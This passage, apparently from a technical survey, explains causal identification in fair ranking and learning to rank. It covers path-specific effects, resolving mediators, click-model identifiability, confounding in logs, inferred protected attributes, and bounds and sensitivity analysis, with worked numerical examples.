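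For a male candidate, this means giving recruiters the career record he has as a man and the test result he would have had as a woman. His career record has to take two values at once, each along a different path. *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, 2005) calls such a variable a *recanting witness*, by analogy with a witness who changes their story. It proves that when a wanted path from S leads to such a variable, and both wanted and unwanted paths lead from it to the outcome, no set of experiments can identify the effect, even if every confounder has been measured.

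Their proof uses two models, which we can dress up as hiring. There are three equally common types of candidate:

| Type | Model 1, as a man | Model 1, as a woman | Model 2, as a man | Model 2, as a woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | break | no break | no break | no break |
| B | no break | break | no break | break |
| C | no break | break | break | break |

In both models, two thirds of men and one third of women have no break. Candidates pass the test exactly when they have no break. Recruiters shortlist everyone who has no break or passes the test, and half of the rest. The models predict the same outcome for every possible experiment, and in both, recruiters shortlist five sixths of men.

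We now give the men the test results they would have had as women. In Model 1, every candidate has an unbroken record either as a man or as a woman, so recruiters shortlist everyone and the rate rises by 1/6. In Model 2, type C candidates have a break in their record both as men and as women, so half of them are still not shortlisted and the rate does not change. The path-specific effect is therefore 1/6 in Model 1 and 0 in Model 2, and we cannot determine from any data which model is true.

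The same problem can affect an ordinary split into direct and indirect effects. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) considers two mediators, L and M, where L affects M and both affect the outcome, Y. If M is the chosen mediator, the route S → L → Y counts as direct and the route S → L → M → Y as indirect, which makes L a recanting witness. Treating L and M as a single block restores identifiability, but it also makes the route through L alone indirect, so the effects being estimated are no longer the original ones.

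The problem does not arise in linear models, because each path contributes the product of its coefficients and it does not matter how a person's two possible careers pair up. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) avoids the problem in another way, by rebuilding the theory on interventions that a future randomised trial could carry out. It proves that its answers are closely tied to those of the older theory except where there is a recanting witness.

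### Direct and indirect leakage in bits

Schamberg and colleagues, whose paper *Direct and Indirect Effects* shares its main title with Pearl's, translate these definitions into information. They use the Kullback-Leibler divergence D(p ‖ q), the number of extra bits needed to encode outcomes that follow p with a code designed for q. For each value s, they compare the scores under do(s) with the scores when one or both routes receive a naturally occurring value s′ instead:

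- Total: D( p(Y | do(s)) ‖ Σ_s′ p(s′) p(Y | do(s′)) )
- Natural direct: D( p(Y | do(s)) ‖ Σ_{s′,m} p(s′) p(m | do(s)) p(Y | do(s′), m) )
- Natural indirect: D( p(Y | do(s)) ‖ Σ_{s′,m} p(s′) p(m | do(s′)) p(Y | do(s), m) )

The total, averaged over s, equals information flow. The formulas use the distribution of scores for every pair of s′ and m, so estimating them takes a lot of data when some pairs are rare.

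If S and the noise in the linear example follow normal distributions, the average total leakage is 0.959 bits, the direct part is 0.076 bits and the indirect part is 0.737 bits. The two parts sum to 0.813 bits, which is less than the total, so subtracting the direct part from the total would overstate the indirect part.

Subtracting the direct part from the total can also give a negative number. Let S be a fair coin, let M copy it, and let Y = S xor M. The two routes cancel, so Y is always 0 and the total is 0 bits. Yet the direct and indirect parts are 1 bit each, so the total minus the direct part is −1 bit. This can't be an amount of leakage, because a divergence is never negative. In units of the score, a negative remainder does make sense, and means that the indirect route pushes the score the opposite way from the direct route. In Pearl's example, a contraceptive pill is suspected of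 causing thrombosis directly while also preventing it, by preventing pregnancies that raise the risk.

Controlled direct leakage can exceed total leakage even when both routes push the score the same way. If we clamp M in the linear example, the score is 0.1S plus a constant, and anyone who sees it can work out S exactly. For a continuous S, the controlled direct leakage is then infinite, while the total leakage is less than one bit. This happens because clamping removes the variation in M that had masked the small direct effect. Indirect leakage in bits therefore needs its own formula, and controlled direct leakage in bits is a poor measure of how far S moves the score.

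### The split depends on the chosen intermediates

Suppose the direct 0.1 in the linear example runs through the applicant's writing style L, with L = 0.5S + noise and score = 0.2L + 0.5M. An analyst who includes only M in the graph finds direct leakage of 0.1. A second who includes both L and M finds none, and a third who includes neither finds that all 0.5 is direct. All three agree on the total, and none has made a mistake. A figure for direct leakage is therefore meaningful only with a list of the variables the analyst held fixed.

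Many neural rankers compute the score from an internal representation alone. If we hold that representation fixed, changing S cannot change the score, so direct leakage is zero and all leakage is indirect, even if the representation is just a copy of the candidate's gender. A useful test of direct leakage therefore has to hold fixed something outside the model, such as career history or exam results. The same problem arises for display position if we hold the model's learned parameters fixed, because position in old logs affects new scores only through those parameters.

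### Measuring the parts in a ranking of loan applicants

Ranks are hard to use as outcomes in a causal model because one candidate's rank limits the ranks left for everyone else. In *On Discrimination Discovery and Removal in Ranked Data using Causal Graph*, Wu, Zhang and Wu (2018) first turn ranks into scores with a Bradley-Terry model, in which the difference between two candidates' scores is the log-odds that one ranks above the other. Wu and colleagues then learn a causal graph from the data, estimate the mean score for each combination of attributes, and apply the natural direct effect formula. They measure the indirect part with the path-specific effect through *redlining attributes*, variables that may stand in for the protected one.

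They tested this on the German Credit data, which describe 1,000 loan applicants, using eight of the 20 attributes. Age was the protected attribute and housing the redlining attribute. They expressed each effect as a share of the favoured group's mean score and flagged any share above 0.05.

| How they ranked applicants | Direct | Indirect, through housing |
|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight sum of attributes, including age | 0.231 | 0.055 |
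| The same sum without age | 0.026 | 0.061 |
| Credit amount | 0.005 | 0.013 |

Wu and colleagues built the two sums themselves, so they knew that both contained indirect leakage and only the sum with age contained direct leakage. The method classifies all four cases correctly. Dropping age left the indirect leakage roughly unchanged, as in the third row of the linear table, because nobody refitted the other weights.

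The margins are small, though. The direct effect in the ranking without age is zero by construction, but the estimate is 0.026. An error of that size could easily have pushed 0.055 or 0.061 below the threshold, and the figures have no confidence intervals.

The paper's repair method makes the smallest shift in mean scores that brings both the direct and indirect effects to 0.05 or below. In the ranking that includes age, it brings both to 0.050. FA\*IR, an earlier method that requires a minimum number of protected candidates in every top section of the list, cut the direct effect to 0.077 but left an indirect effect of 0.066. FairGen, which mixes the groups in set proportions, barely changed the direct effect in the first ranking and introduced one of 0.250 into the credit-amount ranking, which had almost none. These results are good evidence that balancing the groups in a list does not remove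 causal leakage, but weaker evidence that the new method is better, because the comparison uses a measure that only the new method is designed to reduce. The new method also reordered the first ranking more than FA\*IR or FairGen did.

### Letting some mediators count

In *Causal intersectionality for fair ranking*, Yang, Loftus and Stoyanovich (2020) let the analyst declare a mediator *resolving*, a term from Kilbertus and colleagues (2017), if it may legitimately affect the ranking even when it produces a disparity between groups. Their method fits a causal model and recomputes each person's score as if everyone belonged to the same group, such as Black women. It keeps resolving mediators at their observed values and recalculates the others as if the person belonged to that group.

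In the linear example, this gives a score of 0.5M plus a constant if M is resolving, which leaves 0.4 of leakage. If M is not resolving, the candidates' scores differ only because of the noise in M, and no leakage remains.

Yang and colleagues simulated 2,000 applicants to a moving company. Gender affects the hiring score directly, with a weight of 0.12, and indirectly through weight-lifting ability, with a weight of 1 × 0.8. Treating lifting ability as a resolving variable therefore leaves the indirect 0.8 of gender's total 0.92 influence in place. Race has a direct weight of 0.08 and no effect on lifting ability. White men were 40% of applicants and took 62–64% of the top places, while Black women were 14% of applicants and took 3–9%.

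After the adjustment, White men held slightly more than their share of top places and Black men about 1.5 times theirs. Race does not affect lifting ability in this simulation, so removing its direct effect should have left men of both races with equal chances. The gap may be due to chance or an error in the fitted model.

In another version of the simulation, Black applicants are on average better at lifting, with a weight of 0.1, but still face direct discrimination. The indirect advantage is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, the same size as the direct penalty. With these weights, the two would cancel, and an audit of the total effect would miss the discrimination.

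Classifying a mediator as resolving or non-resolving changed the rankings in real data. COMPAS is a commercial score that American courts use to predict reoffending. Yang and colleagues ranked 4,162 defendants from lowest to highest risk, as if to decide whom to release first. White men were 25% of the defendants but held 33–38% of the top places in the original order. The adjusted top 500 contained no White men when the researchers treated prior arrests as a resolving mediator, and only Black defendants when they treated arrests as non-resolving.

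The method also has to run on new candidates, not only on the training data. Yang and colleagues caution that their guarantee may fail if a ranker trained on adjusted records then scores unadjusted ones. In the linear example, if M is non-resolving, the ranker learns a weight of 0.5 on the adjusted mediator. Applying that weight to the raw mediator brings back the full 0.4 of indirect leakage.

### Who decides which mediators are legitimate

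No route from an item's old display position to its new score is legitimate, so the total effect is the right target. For protected attributes, the result can depend on which routes are considered legitimate, as it did for the defendants.

Yang and colleagues let whoever specifies the model decide which mediators are resolving, guided by legal, ethical and social norms. They argue that a causal graph at least makes this judgement explicit, whereas a quota on race but not gender, for instance, only implies that race should not affect hiring and gender may. But a mediator may itself reflect discrimination. Treating prior arrests as resolving excuses any bias in policing, while treating them as non-resolving amounts to saying that policing was biased. An employer who can label mediators freely can excuse almost any indirect effect by labelling the mediators behind it as resolving.

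In *Mind the Gap*, Plecko and Bareinboim (2024) interpret the American legal doctrine of disparate treatment as a ban on direct effects. Disparate impact is broader and can also cover indirect effects and those due to common causes, unless *business necessity* justifies the variables involved. Their scheme still requires the sensitive variable's influence on the score along a justified route to equal its influence on the real outcome along that route, so a ranker may reproduce a disparity but not exaggerate it.

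This answers part of the objection, since calling a variable a business necessity no longer justifies giving it an arbitrary weight. But it makes the recorded outcome the standard of fairness. In Plecko and Bareinboim's hiring example, that outcome is whom human recruiters hired in the past. If those recruiters penalized career breaks too harshly, and career breaks count as a business necessity, the model would have to penalize them just as harshly.

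A list of permitted mediators does not settle whether a decision rule may amplify a small difference in predictions. In the same example, suppose past recruiters hired 49% of women and 51% of men, and a model predicts exactly those probabilities. A company that hires everyone above 50% will hire every man and no women. Plecko and Bareinboim call a rule that forbids such amplification *weak* business necessity and one that allows it *strong*, and they want regulators to say which applies. The same problem arises in rankings whenever someone reads only the top of the list, because a tiny difference in scores can decide who appears there.

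They illustrate the audit with an imagined court that allows COMPAS scores to reflect indirect effects of race and effects of common causes. In the real data, race had no statistically detectable direct effect on reoffending but did have a detectable direct effect on the score. This breaks the court's rules even though they treat every mediator as legitimate, so an audit can find a violation before the dispute over mediators is settled.

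A natural compromise is to accept part of a mediator's influence, but the theory of path-specific effects limits what anyone can estimate. Arrests, for example, reflect both conduct and policing. If the data recorded the two separately and there were no hidden confounders, an analyst could block the route from race through policing and keep the route through conduct, because the blocked arrow starts at race itself. A different kind of compromise accepts a career break as a cause of lower test results but forbids recruiters to react to the break. This makes the break a recanting witness, so without further assumptions, such as linearity, an analyst cannot estimate from any log or experiment how much leakage the rule would permit.

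## What click logs can and cannot identify

A log can leave open something far simpler than a path-specific effect, such as which of two documents is better. Suppose a search engine always shows one document at rank 1, where users click it 40% of the time, and another at rank 2, where users click it 10% of the time. In the position-based click model, each click rate is the examination propensity of the rank times the attractiveness of the document. We can set the propensity at rank 1 to 1, because comparing documents requires only the ratio between propensities. The first document's attractiveness is then 0.4. For the second document we have only the product, 0.1, and many pairs of numbers have that product:

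| Propensity at rank 2 | Attractiveness of the second document | Compared with the first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | Worse |
| 0.25 | 0.4 | Equal |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | Better |

All three rows predict the same clicks, so more data of the same kind would not distinguish them. A quantity is *identifiable* if the distribution of the logged data and the stated assumptions allow only one value for it. Neither the second document's attractiveness nor the leakage from position is identifiable here. A ranker that scores documents by raw click rate gives the second document 0.1. If the engine had shown it at rank 1, its score would have been 0.2, 0.4 or 0.5, depending on which row is correct, so its low position may have lowered its score by 0.1, 0.3 or 0.4.

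Swapping the two documents in some rankings shows which is better. Suppose users click the first document 20% of the time when the engine shows it at rank 2. The propensity at rank 2 is then 0.2/0.4 = 0.5, and the second document's attractiveness is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The first document is better because its attractiveness is 0.4.

### Two-tower models

A two-tower model adds its two parts instead of multiplying them:

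P(click) = σ(bₖ + g), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

The bias tower produces bₖ for rank k, the relevance tower produces g for the document, and σ turns their sum into a probability. After training, the operator discards the bias tower and ranks by g alone.

The same ambiguity appears here as a shift. If we add any number Δₖ to bₖ and subtract it from the g of every document shown at rank k, no click probability changes. If every document appears at only one rank, we can choose a different Δₖ for each rank, which moves whole groups of documents up or down relative to each other. But if a document appears at both rank 1 and rank 2, its g can shift by only one amount, so Δ₁ must equal Δ₂. Hager and colleagues explain that once such documents link all the ranks, the only freedom left is one shift common to every rank. That shift doesn't affect the order of the documents, and setting b₁ to zero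 removes it.

Identifiability always depends on the model. With the swap, the multiplicative model implies that users would click the second document 20% of the time at rank 1, while a two-tower model fitted to the same three click rates implies 22.9%. Both models fit perfectly and both are identified, but at most one is right. Measuring a fourth click rate, for the second document at rank 1, would rule out at least one of them.

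### Connected ranks

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) show in *Identifiability Matters* how many swaps a log needs. They use a non-causal graph in which each point is a rank, and a line joins two ranks if the same query-document pair has appeared at both. They prove that relevance is identifiable, up to a common factor, if and only if the graph is connected, meaning that every rank can be reached from every other along the lines.

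If two explanations give the same click rates and a document appears at both ranks 1 and 2, the explanations must agree on the ratio between the two ranks' propensities, because the document's relevance cancels out. The same holds for any two ranks linked by a chain of shared documents. If some ranks are not linked to the rest, we can double all their propensities and halve the relevance of every document shown there without changing any click rate, provided no probability exceeds 1.

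Oosterhuis (2022), in *Reaching the End of Unbiasedness*, gives an example with four documents and two rankings:

| | Rank 1 | Rank 2 | Rank 3 | Rank 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First ranking | A, 0.90 | B, 0.64 | C, 0.40 | D, 0.05 |
| Second ranking | B, 0.80 | A, 0.72 | D, 0.20 | C, 0.10 |

Each document has appeared at more than one rank, but none has appeared in both the top two ranks and the bottom two. With the propensity at rank 1 set to 1, A's relevance is 0.9 and B's is 0.8. C is twice as relevant as D, but C's relevance could be anything from 0.4 to 1, so C may be the best of the four documents or worse than both A and B. Showing C or D once in the top two would be enough to determine the relevance of both, given accurate click rates.

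If the graph has K separate pieces, K − 1 well-chosen swaps connect it. Chen and colleagues also work out which documents are best to swap. If a document's click rates at the two ranks are p₁ and p₂, the number of displays needed for a given precision is proportional to 1/p₁ + 1/p₂ − 2. In the opening example, this is 5.5 for the first, more popular document and 13 for the second, so the first needs fewer than half as many displays.

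An operator who can't swap anything can instead assume that two unconnected ranks have equal propensities, which Chen and colleagues call *node merging*. The resulting error depends on how much the true propensities differ. In the opening example, treating ranks 1 and 2 as equally visible makes the second document's estimated attractiveness 0.1, half the true value. Merging neighbouring ranks far down the page should cause less error, because their propensities are likely to be closer.

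To test the theorem, Chen and colleagues simulated clicks on a list whose ranks fell into two unconnected pieces. A standard method that learns propensities and relevance together predicted the click probabilities almost perfectly, with a mean squared error below 10⁻⁸, but its relevance estimates had a correlation of only 0.71 with the truth. Checking the click predictions alone would not have revealed this error. One swap raised the correlation to 1.00, and merging two neighbouring ranks raised it to 0.975.

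The graph is easy to connect when there are few ranks and many queries. It becomes harder when the bias tower also uses other features, such as result type or device, because each combination becomes a separate point in the graph. In TianGong-ST, a large public log of real searches, Chen and colleagues counted 20,704 combinations of position and result type, which fell into 2,900 unconnected pieces. In the extreme case, where every impression has its own combination, a model can attribute all the clicks to bias and rate every document equally relevant. Adding detail about how items were shown therefore makes the click model more realistic but can make relevance impossible to recover.

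### Similar documents instead of swaps

Most two-tower models compute relevance from features instead of learning a separate number for each document, so clicks on one document can provide information about the relevance of another. Hager and colleagues prove that this shared information can replace swapping documents between ranks. In their version of the graph, two ranks are joined if the documents shown at them have overlapping features. If the graph is connected and the relevance function is continuous, the model is approximately identifiable up to a constant.

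For the proof, take two models that predict the same clicks. For every document at rank k, their relevance outputs differ by the same amount, Δₖ. Now take a document at rank 1 and a near-twin at rank 2. If neither model's relevance output can change by more than L per unit of distance between features, then

|Δ₁ − Δ₂| ≤ 2L × (distance between the twins)

The closer the twins, the more nearly the two shifts must agree, and the agreement spreads through the connected ranks as before.

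This can work even if the logging policy never varies its ranking for a given query. A page that matches a query moderately well may rank first if the query is obscure and eighth if it is popular, because the competing pages differ. The same features then occur at both ranks, even though each query-document pair always keeps the same rank.

The guarantee can be weak in practice. If L is 1 and the nearest twins are 0.1 apart, the shifts differ by at most 0.2, which changes the odds of a click by a factor of at most 1.22. A deep network whose output can change more sharply might have an L of 20. The shifts could then differ by up to 4, which would change the odds by a factor of up to 55, and the theorem would rule out very little. Twins also become rarer as the number of features grows. Hager and colleagues therefore recommend fewer features and simpler relevance models when a log has no swaps.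 But a simple model may fit users' behaviour badly, and dropping a feature that the logging policy used can open a back-door path and cause confounding.

### Clicks that no reweighting can correct

Swaps and overlap make the parameters of a click model identifiable, but the model still has to describe how users click. Oosterhuis asks which kinds of click behaviour *counterfactual estimators* can correct. These estimators convert each click or non-click into a number that depends on how the system displayed the item, and average the numbers. Examples include inverse propensity weighting and the correction for trust bias that also subtracts a penalty.

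If users click an item with probability P, and the estimator assigns the value f₁ to a click and f₀ to a non-click, the expected value is

P × f₁ + (1 − P) × f₀ = f₀ + P × (f₁ − f₀)

This is a straight-line function of P. The result can therefore equal relevance in every display context, whatever policy collected the log, only if P is a straight-line function of relevance. That means P = α × relevance + β, where α and β may depend on the display but not on the item's own relevance. Oosterhuis proves that no estimator of this kind can be unbiased otherwise, however much data it has.

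Weighting clicks can recover relevance even under some behaviour that looks complicated. If users read down the list and stop at their first click, the chance of a click on an item is its relevance times the chance that no earlier item received a click, so it is proportional to the item's relevance. Weighting fails if users look at the whole list and choose one item, with probability equal to its share of the list's total relevance. For example, if the other items' relevances sum to 0.01, users choose an item of relevance 0.1 about 91% of the time and one of relevance 1 about 99% of the time. No weight that ignores the item's own relevance can turn those two click rates into 0.1 and 1.

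Click models such as two-tower models don't average transformed clicks, so this limit doesn't apply to them. But Oosterhuis found no general guarantee that they recover relevance. Whether they do depends on both the model and the log, and is very hard to check for large neural models.

A convenient assumption can also rule out the bias that a method is meant to correct. Unbiased LambdaMART, a popular method from 2019, assumes that at each rank the click probability is a fixed multiple of relevance and the non-click probability is a fixed multiple of one minus relevance. Oosterhuis shows that, because the two probabilities must sum to 1, both multiples must equal 1 if two items of different relevance appear at the same rank. Clicks at that rank would then have no bias.

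The position-based model makes a milder assumption, called the *examination hypothesis*: position affects clicks only by affecting what users look at. Trust bias already violates it. *Following the Eye-Tracking Evidence* (2026) tested it on carousels, the rows of items that users scroll sideways. The carousels were in random order, so under the hypothesis, items in the same column should have had equal click rates once users had looked at them. In some columns, the rates differed significantly between rows. The result covers only one dataset and one type of page, but Chen and colleagues' theorem depends on this hypothesis.

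Eye tracking can also supply the examination data that click logs lack. *From Latent to Observable Position-Based Click Models in Carousel Interfaces* (2026) fits click models to data that record both examination and clicks. In the opening example, such data would give the propensity at rank 2 directly, without a swap. But if attractiveness changes with rank, eye tracking can't separate the effect of merit from that of position for a document that appears at only one rank.

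Operators can also use propensities from outside the click logs. *LLMs for estimating positional bias in logged interaction data* (2025) explores whether large language models could estimate them when live experiments are not feasible. An outside estimate makes relevance identifiable, but any error in it also distorts the relevance estimate. If the true propensity at rank 2 is 0.5 and the estimate is 0.25, the second document's estimated relevance is twice its true value.

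### Logs from a policy that never varies

Many large systems use a *deterministic* logging policy, which always produces the same ranking for the same user and query. Random variation in the rankings would help with identification, but it is inefficient and risky when there are many items to choose from.

In *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies*, Tanaka, Muroi and colleagues (2026) try to predict from an old policy's click log how much a new ranking policy would earn, for example in sales. The usual estimator weights each session by the new policy's probability of showing the logged ranking, divided by the old policy's probability of showing it. If the old policy always showed the same one of six possible rankings, the other five never appear in the log, and the estimator counts them as earning nothing.

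Their alternative weights the reward from each item by a ratio of click probabilities:

weight = P(click on the item under the new policy) / P(click on the item under the old policy)

In their example, users click an item 20% of the time under the old policy and would click it 48% of the time under the new one, so each sale of that item counts 2.4 times. Tanaka and colleagues prove that the estimator is unbiased under two conditions:

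- Users have some chance of clicking, under the old policy, every item that they might click under the new one.
- What a user does after clicking an item, such as buying it, does not depend on the ranking.

The second condition would fail if, say, people who scroll down to rank 6 are keener buyers than those who click at rank 1.

The proof also assumes that we know the click probabilities, including those under the new policy. In the opening example, if the new policy moves the second document to rank 1, its click probability there could be 0.2, 0.4 or 0.5, so the weight could be 2, 4 or 5. The weights now come from random clicks instead of random rankings, but the analyst still needs overlapping features or outside knowledge to determine how users would click on rankings they never saw.

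In simulations, Tanaka and colleagues estimated the click probabilities with a small neural network and got results close to those obtained with the true probabilities. Their method also had lower error than the usual estimators on KuaiRec, a dataset of video recommendations, though it was still noticeably biased. But they generated the clicks for the KuaiRec test from the user and the video alone, so rank had no effect on them. The test is therefore not evidence that the method can recover position effects from a deterministic log.

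*A Control Function Framework for Mitigating Position Bias in Learning to Rank* (2025) handles deterministic policies differently, by modeling how the old system ranked items and using the variation in position that the features do not explain. This is promising if that variation comes from something like the strength of the competing items. But if it comes from an unrecorded signal that also predicts clicks, the method would wrongly attribute that signal's effect to position.

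### Features that the old ranker used

Unrecorded signals should be rare in principle, because the operator's own software produced every ranking. Merkov, Rohde and colleagues (2025) argue in *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems* that operators create the problem anyway by leaving out features they have.

Their main example is a team that adds a feature to its recommender, decides that it isn't worth the engineering cost, and removes it. Suppose the feature is whether a customer is new or returning, half of customers are each, and the system recommends one of two products:

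| | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| Click rate, returning customers | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Click rate, new customers | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Average over all customers | 0.16 | 0.175 |
| Click rate in the log | 0.272 | 0.115 |

The policy that uses the feature shows each group its preferred product 90% of the time and the other product 10%. Product A's clicks therefore come mostly from returning customers, who click more on everything. When the team trains a model on this log without the feature, the model ranks A above B, although B is the better choice for a system that can't tell the groups apart.

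The remedy is back-door adjustment for the dropped feature, done separately for each combination of the features that the new model keeps. The example has no other features, so the adjustment weights returning and new customers equally, which recovers 0.16 and 0.175. The new model can serve recommendations without the dropped feature, but the analyst needs that feature in the log to train the model correctly.

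If the team retrains every day on the previous day's log, the error lasts only one day. The confounded model ignores customer type when choosing what to recommend, so its own log is free of this confounding. But in an A/B test where only one version uses the feature and both train on the combined log, the version without the feature stays confounded for as long as the test runs. It then looks worse than it is, which makes the feature seem more valuable. Training each version on its own log fixes this but leaves each with less data.

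Merkov and colleagues describe the same error in systems where one team predicts clicks, another predicts purchases, and each team chooses its own features. They demonstrate the feature-engineering and A/B-testing errors in simulations with 400,000 samples. The mechanism is convincing, but they don't measure confounding in a live system, so the word "pervasive" in their title depends on how common these practices are.

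Differences between users can act as an omitted feature too. *Addressing Personalized Bias for Unbiased Learning to Rank* (2025) points out that existing corrections treat all clicks as coming from an average user. If a personalised ranker orders results differently for patient users, who read further down the page, then rank and reading habits are correlated, and a single propensity for each rank cannot separate their effects.

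Even a swap can mislead if the reason for it also affects the document's attractiveness. Suppose the engine in the opening example moves the first document down to rank 2 on days when it is out of the news, and its attractiveness on those days is 0.3 instead of 0.4. Its click rate at rank 2 is then 0.15 instead of 0.20. An analyst who doesn't know the reason estimates the propensity as 0.375, and the second document's attractiveness as 0.27 instead of 0.2. The swap connects the ranks, as Chen and colleagues require, but the document's attractiveness differs between them. Hager and colleagues prove more generally that when a click model is wrong, errors that correlate with placement can bias it even if it is identifiable.

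### Items the log never shows

Click logs are consistent with any attractiveness from 0 to 1 for an item that the system never displayed, unless its features resemble those of items that users saw.

Clicks on similar items help only if the system chose what to show based on the recorded features alone. Suppose two recipes have identical features, but the system showed only one because an editor had tasted both and preferred it. Using the shown recipe's click rate for the other would probably overestimate how often users would click on it.

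Selection also causes problems for analysts who try to learn the causal graph from data. Several graphs can imply the same statistical independences, so the data usually do not determine the direction of every arrow. *Interventional Fairness on Partially Known Causal Graphs* (Zuo, Li and colleagues, 2024) considers all the graphs that fit the data and shows when the effect of a protected attribute is the same in all of them, and so identifiable without knowing which graph is true. A safe alternative is to predict only from variables that the attribute does not affect in any of the graphs, plus any the analyst considers legitimate, but this makes predictions less accurate. Both approaches assume no hidden common causes and no selection. A log of only the applicants that an earlier ranker displayed would violate the second assumption if gender and skill affected who was displayed.

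### Protected attributes nobody recorded

An audit for gender or race bias usually requires each person's gender or race. *Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* (2023) notes that privacy laws often prevent operators from collecting this information. Analysts may then try to infer it, for example from names.

Random errors in the inferred labels make leakage look smaller than it is. Suppose men's average score is 0.6 and women's is 0.4, the groups are equally large, and the labels are wrong for 10% of each group regardless of score. The people labelled as women then average 0.42 and those labelled as men average 0.58, so the measured gap is 0.16 instead of 0.20. If we know the error rate, we can recover the true gap by dividing the measured gap by 1 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.8.

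Label errors that are related to the score can make the measured gap larger than the true one. Suppose the labelling software labels candidates as women if they have had a career break and as men otherwise, and the ranker deducts 0.3 for a break and ignores everything else. If 30% of women and 10% of men have had a break, the true gap between women and men is 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. The measured gap is 0.3, five times as large. Dividing by an overall error rate won't correct this, because the errors depend on the same career breaks that lower the score.

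Without any assumption about the errors, we can still limit how large the gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates could be. Suppose half of all candidates have names that belong to women 95% of the time, and recruiters shortlist 20% of these candidates. The other half have names that belong to women 5% of the time, and recruiters shortlist 40% of them. At most 5% of the first half are shortlisted men, so between 15% and 20% are shortlisted women. In the second half, between 0% and 5% are shortlisted women. Women are half of all candidates, so their shortlisting rate is between 15% and 25%. The men's and women's rates must average 30%, the overall rate, so the men's rate is between 35% and 45% and exceeds the women's by 10 to 30 percentage points.

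The range is wide, but it excludes zero. It describes a disparity, which equals the total effect of gender on shortlisting only if nothing confounds the two and the way people entered the log did not create a correlation between them.

### Bounds

*Partial identification* means finding the range of values that fit the data and the assumptions. In the opening example, the second document's attractiveness must be at least 0.1, if users examine rank 2 no more often than rank 1, and at most 1. If outside evidence puts the propensity at rank 2 between 0.4 and 0.8, the range shrinks to between 0.125 and 0.25. The whole range is below the first document's attractiveness of 0.4, which is enough to rank the two documents without knowing the exact value. The second document would belong above the first only if the propensity at rank 2 were below 0.25.

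Bounds are also possible for the path-specific effects that no experiment can identify. In the earlier hiring example, recruiters see a man's own career record together with the test result he would have had as a woman. The effect is 1/6 in one model and 0 in the other, and no experiment could distinguish the two. It depends on the unknown share of men who would have had a career break both as men and as women. One third of men have a break, so this share is between 0 and one third. Half of these men miss the shortlist, so the effect must lie between 0 and 1/6, the values in the two models. An employer could at least rule out a larger effect. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (2026) applies partial identification to harm along particular paths.

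### How strong would a hidden cause have to be?

*Sensitivity analysis* allows for hidden confounding up to a stated strength and reports the range of effects that remain possible. *Causal Inference on Networks under Misspecified Exposure Mappings* (2026) describes the *marginal sensitivity model*, which Tan introduced in 2006, as the most common version. When it is applied to rankings, a hidden signal may multiply or divide the odds of a top position by at most a limit Λ among items with the same recorded features. If Λ is 1, there is no hidden confounding.

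Suppose a set of items have identical features, and a policy puts half of them on top and half below. Users click 30% of those on top and 10% of those below. Position may not account for all of this threefold difference, because the policy may have used an unrecorded quality signal to decide which items went on top.

To find the smallest possible effect of position, we first ask how often users would have clicked the lower items if they had been on top. Under the model, this rate can be as low as 0.30/Λ. Similarly, if the top items had been below, users would have clicked them at a rate of up to 0.10 × Λ, for the values of Λ used here. Averaging each figure with the observed half gives

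smallest rate with all items on top = 0.15 + 0.15/Λ
largest rate with all items below = 0.05 + 0.05Λ

Dividing the first by the second gives the smallest possible effect, and the same reasoning in reverse gives the largest:

| Λ | Smallest effect of being on top | Largest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 times | 3 times |
| 1.5 | 2 times | 4.5 times |
| 2 | 1.5 times | 6 times |
| 3 | No effect | 8 times |

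A Λ of 3 can explain the whole gap in click rates between the top and lower positions. Suppose half the items are good and half are bad, and position has no effect on clicks. Users click good items 40% of the time and bad items never. If three quarters of the items on top are good but only one quarter of those below are, the click rates are 30% and 10%, as in the log.

So position must have some effect unless the hidden signal could triple the odds of a top place. We can't tell from the log whether such a signal existed, but someone who knows the old ranker may be able to. If the policy was meant to put better items on top, the lower half of the range is more plausible.

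### Sensitivity analysis for protected attributes

*The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding* (Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues, 2019) applies this approach to scores intended to be *counterfactually fair*, meaning that a person's score would have been the same if they had belonged to another group. One example predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades and admission test scores. In the assumed causal graph, race affects both inputs, and earlier grades affect test scores.

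A standard way to make the prediction fair is to subtract from each input the part that its causes predict, and use only what is left over. If the graph is right, these residuals do not depend on race. But a hidden factor, such as family circumstances, might affect both grades and test scores. Kilbertus and colleagues represent it as a correlation between the residuals and measure the damage in four steps:

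1. Choose a correlation and refit the causal model with it.
2. Use the new model to compute what each student's grades and test score would have been had the student been of another race.
3. Feed these values into the original, supposedly fair predictor.
4. Average the squared changes in its predictions.

The correlation is not identifiable in general, so the analyst repeats the steps for a range of values and asks experts which values are plausible. With more than two inputs, the worst case may not occur when every correlation is at its limit, so Kilbertus and colleagues search for it by numerical optimisation.

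In the law school data, unfairness jumped as soon as the correlation moved away from zero, rose slowly between about 0.1 and 0.9, and then rose sharply again. Kilbertus and colleagues suspect that a poorly fitting model caused the initial jump and that numerical instability caused the final rise. Data from a 2014 survey of British health service staff showed a similar pattern. At every level of confounding, the fair predictor had lower unfairness than two ordinary predictors, one that used race and one that left it out.

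That comparison is weaker than it looks. For the fair predictor, Kilbertus and colleagues measured how much predictions changed with race. For the ordinary predictors, they measured how far predictions differed from the fair predictor's. By the second measure, an equally fair predictor that used other information would count as unfair because its predictions would also differ. The curves are more useful for showing how quickly a guarantee weakens than for showing that one method is better.

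Later work gives bounds without requiring the analyst to choose a correlation. Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, use a Bayesian method to bound several fairness measures for the COMPAS reoffending score. They find that being older rather than younger directly lowers the score. They also find a positive *spurious* effect for African-American defendants compared with all others, meaning an association due to common causes rather than an influence of race on the score. In both cases the data determine the direction of the effect but not its exact size.

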